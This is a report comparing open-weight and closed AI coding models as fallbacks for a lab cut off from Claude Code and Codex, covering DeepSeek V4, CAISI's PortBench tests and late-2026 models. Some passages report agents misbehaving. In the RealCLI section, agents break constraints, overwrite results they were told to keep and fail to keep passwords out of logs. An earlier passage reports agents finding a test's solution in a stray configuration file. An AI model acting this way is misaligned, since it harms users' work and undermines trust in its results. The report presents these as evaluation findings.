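Every closed model in the test is a Claude model, although GPT-5.4 scored well above Opus 4.6 on one of the public coding benchmarks that DeepSeek ran. A lab that has lost all closed tools has also lost Codex, and the test doesn't measure how well V4 would replace it.

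However, DeepSeek published a table in which its own model finishes fourth of six, when it could have picked 30 tasks that made V4 win. The test is probably an honest attempt that still favors V4. If so, the 67% is more likely to overstate than understate how V4 would do elsewhere relative to Claude.

### What DeepSeek's staff said

DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. It asked whether V4-Pro was ready to be their default and primary coding model, compared with other frontier models. Of those who replied, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no.

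The sample leaves out anyone who had not adopted V4-Pro for daily work, some of whom may have avoided it because they preferred something else. The respondents were judging their employer's main product, just before or after its launch. The sampling error on the 52% is about 11 points either way, but these biases matter more, and a larger survey would not have removed them.

DeepSeek also asked about readiness, and a model can be ready to serve as the default without being as good as the one it replaces. An engineer might accept a slightly weaker model because it keeps company code in-house, or because no outside vendor can withdraw it. The result is still useful to a lab planning a fallback, because most respondents, who included researchers at a lab that trains large models, thought they could do their normal work with V4-Pro. The survey does not show how much slower they would be than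 with Claude, since DeepSeek did not ask about speed or time their work.

The complaints are more informative than the percentages, because employees had little reason to invent them. Respondents found V4-Pro satisfactory on most tasks but mentioned trivial mistakes, misread vague prompts and occasional overthinking. Dealing with each of these takes time that a pass rate may not measure. Engineers who expect trivial mistakes have to review even successful runs, and those who expect the model to misread vague prompts have to write longer ones. Overthinking can keep users waiting even when the model reaches the right answer.

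In KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?*, Huang Dongxu, co-founder and chief technology officer of the software company PingCAP, places V4-Pro around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, below DeepSeek's own comparison with Opus 4.6. Huang had nevertheless switched completely to V4 after using Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 as agents, and was pleased with it. Huang's tasks were mostly email, writing, calendars and web browsing, which Huang says don't require especially strong coding ability. The lower rating is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the likely biases in DeepSeek's survey.

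### The public benchmarks and the models V4 was not compared with

V4 looks closer to Opus 4.6 on public coding benchmarks than on DeepSeek's own tasks. DeepSeek mainly compared V4 with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the time V4 came out on April 24, 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 (April 16) and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 (April 23). Handy AI compared V4's scores with those that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for these newer models. The table combines the two comparisons, with scores in per cent.

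| Benchmark | V4-Pro-Max | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 87.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

V4 trails Opus 4.6 by at most two points on the two SWE-bench tests and beats it on Terminal-Bench. On DeepSeek's internal tasks, it trails what is probably the same Claude model by 13 points. This fits with open-weight models' longer lag on private benchmarks. The contrast could be chance, since there are only 30 internal tasks, but it appears even though DeepSeek picked those tasks itself.

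V4 compares less well with the newer closed models. It trails Opus 4.7 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified and nine on SWE-bench Pro, and GPT-5.5 by almost 15 on Terminal-Bench. These scores come from different companies using different harnesses, and the SWE-bench Pro figures predate the repair of its many faulty tasks, so small differences mean little, but the 15-point gap is too large to dismiss for those reasons. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, also judged on the day of V4's release that GPT-5.5 was materially better than every other model at some tasks.

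Handy AI accuses DeepSeek of avoiding a comparison with Opus 4.7, since DeepSeek had a week to run one. The complaint is fair for the public benchmarks, which a large company can rerun in days, but less fair for the internal test, where people may have had to grade each new answer against a rubric. A lab that lost access to closed tools on April 24 would have lost Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek's internal test included neither. The lab's drop in performance would therefore probably have been larger than the test's gap between 67% and 80%.

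A lab that could not run V4-Pro and used the smaller V4-Flash instead would lose still more performance on some kinds of work. At full effort, V4-Flash scores 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost matching V4-Pro, but only 56.9% on Terminal-Bench, 11 points below V4-Pro. The smaller model seems adequate for fixing well-described bugs but noticeably weaker in long command-line sessions.

V4 is cheaper than its closed rivals. On the release-day price list compiled by the software developer Simon Willison, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from V4-Pro, $25 from Opus 4.7 and $30 from GPT-5.5. A lab could spend the savings on running V4 several times on each task and keeping the best result, which works when an automatic test can identify it. DeepSeek needed rubrics for its own tasks, which suggests that on much of a lab's work an engineer would have to read every attempt, so the lab would save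 money but lose time.

### DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag

DeepSeek states in its technical report that V4 trails the frontier by roughly three to six months. A company with a product to sell has no reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

The internal test implies a similar lag. If V4 was about as good as Opus 4.5 on DeepSeek's tasks, it was about five months behind, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a lag of under three months, if V4 was really as good as Opus 4.6 (February 2026), or about seven months, if it was only as good as Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The lag could also be longer than the comparison with Claude suggests, because an OpenAI or Google model that DeepSeek did not test may have reached the same level before Opus 4.5.

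Outside estimates of V4-Pro's lag behind closed models vary just as widely, from 2.2 months in the Artificial Analysis series to about eight months from CAISI, whose tests included unpublished tasks. Five months is near the middle of that range. With task lengths doubling every four months, a five-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as V4 could.

All these figures are for the preview version released in April. SemiAnalysis lists an updated V4-Pro from August 2026, which DeepSeek's 30-task comparison does not cover.

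## US government tests on unpublished coding tasks

DeepSeek had a commercial interest in making V4 look good. The next most detailed tests come from CAISI, whose interest, if it has one, is the opposite. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish what it finds. It has reported coding results for open-weight models four times, and the two most recent reports include a test that it built and keeps private.

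### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best DeepSeek model, V3.1, was furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. For coding, that is a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points.

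Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, hardly changed this. CAISI measured it at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, below both GPT-5 (63.0%) and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 42.6%, so a lab that wanted an American fallback would have given up considerably more performance.

Both evaluations relied on a public coding test, and CAISI has since described how answers can leak into such tests even when a model never saw them in training. On SWE-bench Verified, a code repository's history can contain the fix. In a cybersecurity test, CAISI realised that agents had found a solution in an accidentally included configuration file.

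### PortBench

In PortBench, the private test, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. In a hypothetical example, the agent gets the Python code for a tool that filters log files and has to write a Rust program that behaves the same way, including the options it accepts, the format of its output and its response to bad input. The grader runs the new program on test cases that the agent has not seen. The score is the highest percentage of those cases that the port passed.

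Ports can earn partial credit, so a score of 44% does not mean that 44% of them work. Many may work only partly, and a tool that mishandles half its inputs is of little use until somebody fixes it.

Some of a lab's work resembles these porting tasks, such as moving experiment code to a new framework or rewriting slow Python in C++. Porting also requires an agent to work on a whole program, whereas most tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only a short fix. But the original program shows nearly everything the new one should do, so PortBench doesn't test how a model handles vague prompts, which caused problems for V4's users at DeepSeek.

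The table combines results for DeepSeek V4 Pro from CAISI (2026) with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Only the GLM-5.2 report includes standard errors, shown after ±.

| Model | PortBench (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 79 |
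| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro is about five points behind Opus 4.6 and seven behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, it trails them by 16 and 34 points, respectively. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

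The PortBench error margins are wide, probably because the test is small; their size suggests about a hundred programs or fewer. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are too close to rank. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points (95% interval roughly 7 to 31, if the two errors are independent) and GPT-5.5 by 36 points (26 to 46). The open-weight models are clearly behind, but the gap to Opus 4.8 could be small or very large.

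### What a lab loses depends on what it was using

V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 16 to 19 points lower on PortBench than Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and 34 to 36 points lower than GPT-5.5. With V4 Pro, 56% of test cases failed, compared with 40% with Opus 4.6 and 22% with GPT-5.5. Engineers at a lab that switched to V4 Pro would therefore have had 1.4 times as many failures to fix on these tasks as with Opus 4.6, and two and a half times as many as with GPT-5.5.

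GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench, as large a gap as the one between Opus 4.8 and V4 Pro. A lab that lost only OpenAI's models and moved from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 would have lost as many points on this test as one that moved from Opus 4.8 to V4 Pro. If a lab had lost only Claude, it could have scored higher by switching to GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by six points, so it would be rash to choose a replacement based on either test alone.

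Mythos Preview scored highest on both tests, but few labs had access that could be withdrawn. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations so that they could find flaws in critical software first.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, may be the most useful comparison for a lab planning ahead, because V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as it did on both coding tests. An engineering manager could roughly preview a cutoff by restricting the team to GPT-5.4 mini for a week. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI left PortBench out because the cost comparison could not yet handle partial credit.

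### How the results become one ability score

CAISI's best-known finding about V4 Pro is that it trails frontier American models by about eight months. That figure comes from all nine benchmarks in the evaluation, which cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The method is item response theory, which Epoch AI's index also uses. CAISI's version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

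probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Unlike Epoch's formula, this one has no slope, which amounts to assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). For two models on the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

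CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones that help to place earlier models. On its ability scale, each 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 12 times as high (3^2.3). In July, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a factor of ten, which would make the ratio about 14.

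GPT-5.5 has twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, but this does not mean it solves twelve times as many tasks. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Where V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than five percentage points. The practical difference is greatest on tasks that V4 Pro can only sometimes do, so a lab that mostly gives its agents routine jobs would notice it less. Opus 4.6 has a much smaller lead of 199 points, which triples the odds and raises an even chance to 75%.

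GPT-5.5 scored 78% overall on PortBench and V4 Pro scored 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. On SWE-bench Verified the ratio is 1.5. Both ratios are below 12, partly because a benchmark's total includes tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models, along with the tasks that separate them. The PortBench ratio is close to those on the cybersecurity and abstract reasoning tests, which are about 5 and 4. The SWE-bench Verified ratio is closer to the ratio of about 1.3 on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems.

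### From points to months

CAISI converted the score into a lag by finding the American model whose ability V4 Pro matched. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's successive best models, and the American line is ahead by about the same amount.

GPT-5.5's large lead has little effect on V4 Pro's lag in months. If GPT-5.5 had been no better than Opus 4.6, V4 Pro would have trailed the leader by 199 points instead of 460, but it would still have matched GPT-5, so the lag would still have been eight months. The American frontier also rose unevenly. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, the frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, and more than half of that rise came in the eleven weeks between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Losing access in January 2026 would therefore have set a lab back much less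 than losing it in late April.

Sampling error hardly affects the eight-month estimate of the lag. V4 Pro's score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points, and the American frontier gains that much in about two weeks at its average pace. The choice of tests matters far more. In its next evaluation, in July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, yet GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than V4 Pro had. Something other than porting code must therefore have reduced the lag from eight months to six. One possible reason is that the July results omit ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

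### Whether CAISI favoured American models

CAISI is not a neutral party. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that the gap between American and Chinese models widens in CAISI's chart but stays about constant in the Artificial Analysis index. Hacker News commenter ollin reads the V4 Pro results as a sign that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, but adds that a less charitable reading is that the government is praising its own country's models on tests that only it can run.

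An evaluator can bias a comparison without faking results by fixing only the bugs that hurt one side's models. As precautions, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro on servers it rented using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The commitment prevented CAISI from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but not from choosing tests that would favor American models. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so matching that score would not reveal a fault in how the model used tools.

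DeepSeek's own results are a better reason to believe the PortBench gap. V4 scored 13 points below what was probably Claude Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's internal coding test, and 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The tests are small and quite different, so the close match is partly luck. Still, two organisations with opposite interests both found V4 substantially behind on unpublished tasks.

The GLM-5.2 report could also make closed models look more capable than they are for paying customers, because CAISI tested them with system-level safeguards switched off, which customers cannot do. This matters a good deal for hacking, where the safeguards block requests, but they would probably not interfere with porting a log filter.

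### The harness and the token limit

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that CAISI ran its coding tests with a ReAct agent, a minimal harness. Developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would use each model's preferred harness and prompts. They cite Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that has been ported from the language Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes, although benchmarks with simple set-ups imply that such ports are impossible.

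The Bun port is good evidence that PortBench understates what the best agents can do. It doesn't show that open-weight models would close the gap in a better harness, because closed models would improve too. SWE-bench Verified scores allow a rough check. V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests and 73.6% in CAISI's, a drop of seven points, while Opus 4.6 fell by only about two, from 80.8% to 79%. CAISI's set-up may therefore have lowered V4 Pro's score by five points more than Claude's, and correcting for a similar effect on PortBench would shrink a 16-point gap to 11. But Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro when it moved from a standard harness to Claude Code, and the strongest open-weight models scored nearly the same in all three harnesses that Dan and colleagues tried. Running each model in its preferred harness could as easily widen the gap as narrow it.

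The token limit is a stronger objection for a lab's purposes. Each PortBench run had a budget of one million weighted tokens, and each SWE-bench Verified run had half that. CAISI counts every token the model writes in full, each distinct token it reads at 23%, and all input, including text the harness resends at every step, at a further 2%. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct ones and takes in 20 million in total as the conversation grows would use 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, most of the PortBench budget. A model that reasons at length could run out before finishing a long port, and DeepSeek's staff complained that V4 sometimes overthinks.

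The same token budget also costs much less with V4 Pro than with GPT-5.5. At the prices on V4's release day, the cost of a million output tokens from GPT-5.5 would have bought more than eight million from V4 Pro, so a lab could let V4 Pro work much longer than CAISI did. Whether that would help depends on how many failed runs hit the token limit and how many ended because the model submitted a faulty port. CAISI's reports don't give that breakdown. If most failed runs hit the limit, PortBench overstates how much work a lab's agents would fail to finish, though the lab would still lose time waiting for them.

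### Eight months overall and the lag in coding

Brand and Lambert also dispute the eight-month figure. They attribute V4 Pro's large deficit in ability points to three tests: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI had run V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert note that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between about three and seven months since R1.

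A few tests produce most of the gap, and they are nearly the only ones that could. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is better. Brand and Lambert both consider the benchmarks imperfect, but Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

A better reason not to apply the eight-month figure to coding is that CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, so software engineering accounts for a fifth of the fit. ARC-AGI-2 is the only current test listed under abstract reasoning, so it may count for as much as all the coding tests together. A lab that needs an agent to edit training code has little reason to give visual puzzles or hacking challenges that much weight. The weighting does not affect the PortBench scores.

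PortBench alone gives only a minimum for the lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored well below Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was more than four months behind on this kind of work. Determining whether the lag is five months or ten would require PortBench scores for older closed models such as GPT-5, which CAISI's tables don't include. A lag of six to eight months is plausible for long coding tasks, but the evidence for it comes as much from other organisations' private tests as from CAISI.

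Newer CAISI evaluations don't narrow this down, because they cover only hacking. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, so K3's progress suggests that open-weight models were getting better at long tasks. By September, according to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI had found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Neither evaluation tested whether open-weight models had also improved at porting a program.

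## Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 as replacements in late 2026

By December 2026, a lab that lost access to Claude Code and Codex had better replacements than V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all released stronger open-weight models between July and November, and three American companies had open-weight models too. The best of these models score about as well as closed ones on coding tasks of ordinary difficulty but fall behind on the hardest. The largest need more hardware than many small labs have.

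### What a lab could download

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists sizes and release dates for most of the models in the table, and the developers' reports supply the rest. All are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, largely determines how much computation the token takes, but a lab needs enough memory to hold all the parameters. The last column gives the memory needed to store them at 4 bits each, a common compressed format.

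| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | 2.8 trillion | 16 of 896 experts | 1.40 TB |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | August | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.20 TB |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August | 743 billion | – | 0.37 TB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | September | 748 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 0.37 TB |
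| Beam | Reflection AI | November | 501 billion | 23 billion | 0.25 TB |
| Hy3 | Tencent | July | 295 billion | 21 billion | 0.15 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (update) | DeepSeek | July | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.14 TB |

V4.1 Flash's total parameter count includes 196 billion in a lookup memory, and the model uses only a small part of that memory at a time.

Moonshot followed K3 with the stronger K3.1 Pro in November, but most of the detailed coding tests compare K3 with slightly older closed models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A lab cut off in December would lose access to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer releases on both sides partly offset each other, since K3.1 Pro is only about one Claude release behind on the index that Raschka uses.

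A lab that could not use Chinese models would have a weaker fallback. American alternatives include Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines released in July. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, compared with 93 for the Chinese model K3.1 Pro, so avoiding Chinese models would add about three months to the lag.

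### Coding tasks of ordinary difficulty

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. Scale AI and Reflection AI ran SWE-bench Pro V2, the corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, using Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex for the GPT models and mini-SWE-agent for the open-weight models. The other four columns come from DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek tested its own model with mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE, a set of original engineering tasks, and with its own harness on Terminal-Bench.

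| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2 | V2, 51 hard tasks | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 74.0 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
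| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 84.3 | 66.9 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 74.2 | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 56.9 | – | – | – | – |

On SWE-bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 is level with GPT-6 Astra, and GLM-5.3 is level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan and colleagues give 95% intervals of 96.0 to 98.5 for K3 and 95.2 to 98.0 for Astra, so a lab that switched from Codex to K3 would probably notice no drop on tasks like these. Inkling, the only American open-weight model in the table, solves 29 of the 51 hard tasks, while K3 solves 45.

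Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during the runs, so no model could download a fix, but they note that all the fixes are older than the models. Any of the models may have memorised some of the fixes during training.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer separates these models. Five of them score between 88% and 91%, and V4.1 Flash's score ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in DeepSeek's harness, depending only on the harness. Fable 5 scored 80.4% in a neutral harness, according to *openJiuwen*, and 83.1% in Claude Code. DeepSeek's 90.6% is above the public leaderboard's top score of 87.4%, but DeepSeek ran the test under its own conditions, so V4.1 Flash may not be ahead.

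V4.1 Flash ties with Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a benchmark that is not yet saturated. But unlike the other strong open-weight models, V4.1 Flash depends a good deal on its harness in this benchmark. It solves 74.2% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 69.8% in Claude Code and about 65.5% in both Codex and OpenCode. DeepSeek ran each task eight times, so luck in single runs is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference. A lab's engineers would want to try several harnesses before choosing one.

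Kimi K3 also does well at writing fast code for AI chips, which researchers at AI labs need whenever a new idea would run too slowly in plain PyTorch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places it at the frontier with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests this skill.

Dan and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Pro V2, K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling typically wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text in a failed run as in a successful one, so an engineer usually waits longer for a wrong answer than for a right one. Runs where the model tested its code again after the last edit had about twice the odds of success, so a lab might get better results if its harness required a final test.

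### The hardest and longest tasks

The models' scores differ more on the newer versions of Terminal-Bench. On version 4.0, Opus 5 solves 51.8% of tasks, V4.1 Flash 31.2% and Kimi K3 12.6%. A lab that replaced Opus 5 would have 1.4 times as many failures on such tasks with V4.1 Flash and 1.8 times as many with K3. K3 scored this low even though it was the best open-weight model on SWE-bench Pro V2 and within a point of Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

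DeepSeek attributes the gap on version 4.0 to science-oriented tasks that need expert knowledge. An AI lab's work also needs expert knowledge, though of a narrower kind. DeepSeek has no reason to exaggerate Opus 5's lead over its own model, so it is believable that Opus 5 is ahead. K3's score is less certain, because a competitor published it and K3 may do better in a harness that suits it.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a much smaller lead. It beats GLM-5.3 by two points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and six on version 3.0. On NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent builds a whole code repository from a description, V4.1 Flash scores 65.4, ahead of Sol's 56.8 but behind Opus 5's 75.3. On ProgramBench, another test of large programming jobs, V4.1 Flash produces a nearly complete solution in 20.3% of attempts, compared with 23.0% for Sol and 37.0% for Opus 5. So in the summer of 2026, a lab that lost Claude would have given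 up more on hard tasks than one that lost Sol. The ranking was the opposite in the spring, when OpenAI's model was well ahead of Anthropic's on CAISI's porting test.

V4.1 Flash scores higher when it has more time. DeepSeek ran it on FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering tasks, with time limits from one to 20 hours. A single agent's average score rose from 10.5% at one hour to 28.2% at 20 hours. A team of agents, in which a leader hands out work and the others edit the same repository, rose from 13.5% to 32.9%. DeepSeek published no scores for closed models under the same conditions. It also left out every task that needs a GPU, and those tasks are the most like an AI lab's own work.

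Teams made a bigger difference on ProgramBench. On a filtered set of 172 tasks, a single V4.1 Flash agent peaked at 20.4%, while a team reached 30.0% after eight hours. The team's score is above Sol's on the full set and below Opus 5's, so a lab could close part of the gap by using more computing power. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and it compared the best team set-up it found with the best single agent. Closed models can also work in teams, so the gap to a lab that still has Claude might not shrink.

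DeepSeek writes that V4.1 Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. That may be true of everyday office work and small code changes, but the model fails most tasks on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0. DeepSeek is more careful in its conclusion, which says that the experience of using the model daily is highly comparable to using Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but that a gap remains on the most challenging tasks.

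### RealCLI: agents that have to work with a user

Engineers usually add requirements, change their minds and correct mistakes while an agent is working. RealCLI, published in October 2026 by researchers at two Chinese universities and IQuest Research, tests whether agents can handle this. The study covers eleven models, none of them the researchers' own.

RealCLI has 101 command-line tasks derived from logs of real use. Twelve are software engineering tasks, and seven involve AI models and algorithms, including model training and deployment. Each agent attempts every task in two ways. In one, it gets complete instructions and works alone for up to six hours. In the other, it gets an incomplete request, and a simulated user then supplies the missing information and makes corrections. In a typical task, the user holds back about 16 pieces of information and stages six situations to test the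 agent's behaviour, such as approving one dangerous command to see whether the agent treats that as permission for others.

In RealCLI, GLM-5.3 plays the user by following a script, so the test does not measure how well agents work with real people. The script makes the test repeatable and prevents the simulated user from hinting at the right behaviour. A real engineer might be more helpful than this user, or much less clear.

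An automatic check determines whether the task succeeded. The researchers also score how well the agent collaborated, for example whether it followed corrections, admitted uncertainty and asked before doing something destructive. The joint score is the success rate multiplied by this collaboration score. In one harness, Opus 5 succeeded on 62.4% of tasks and scored 60.2% on collaboration, for a joint score of 37.6%.

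The table shows each model's average published score, in per cent, across the study's three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and Terminus-2, a research harness that works with any model.

| Model | Success with full instructions | Success with simulated user | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 59 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 52 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 48 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57 | 58 | 22 |
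| Qwen3.8 Max | 48 | 55 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 53 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48 | 44 | 10 |

V4.1 Flash completes as many tasks as Opus 5 both with and without the simulated user. DeepSeek's staff complained in the spring that V4 misread vague prompts, but in this test V4.1 Flash completes no fewer tasks when it starts with an incomplete request. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max do better with the simulated user than with complete instructions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models asking for clarification and using the answers.

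Small differences in the table mean little, because with 101 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of up to five points in a single run. Liu and colleagues describe all scores as averages over three runs, but many of the success rates may come from one run. Nearly all of them equal a whole number of tasks out of 101, which should be true of only about a third of three-run averages.

Opus 5's lead in the joint score depends mostly on one harness. V4.1 Flash's joint score was 8.0% in Terminus-2, 26.9% in Codex and 30.7% in Claude Code, where Opus 5 scored 27.4%. Qwen3.8 Max reached 35.2% in Codex, close to Opus 5's best result in any harness. Codex is open source, so a lab could keep using it after losing OpenAI's models.

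The scoring method exaggerates these swings. An agent gets credit for a type of situation only if it behaves perfectly in at least 75% of the tasks where that situation arises. An agent at 76% gets full credit, while one at 74% gets none.

The ways agents failed are more useful to a lab than the ranking. In Claude Code, the eleven models together followed a change of requirements 98.8% of the time, but they kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% of the relevant cases and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%. An agent might switch an experiment to a new dataset as asked but overwrite the old results, despite having been told an hour earlier not to. Agents often seemed to understand the constraints they broke. In over half the cases where the finished work broke a constraint and the agent's communication could be checked, everything it had told the user about that constraint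 was correct.

Both closed and open-weight models have these failures, so a lab that kept its access to closed models would still face them. In Codex and Terminus-2, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero for safety, which includes backing up data before overwriting it and keeping passwords out of logs. Opus 5 scored between 43 and 60 across the three harnesses. A lab that moved from Claude to GLM-5.3 would need stricter limits on what its agents can delete, which a lab using Sol should already have.

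### Whether the lag fell to three to five months

Interconnects wrote in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. It made this estimate within days of K3's launch, before Moonshot had released the weights, and based it partly on K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index.

scaling01 calculated the lag on two indexes and got quite different answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was about a month and a half behind. On Epoch's index, its preliminary score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Epoch score of 155.5 had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, so the real lag could be somewhat shorter or longer.

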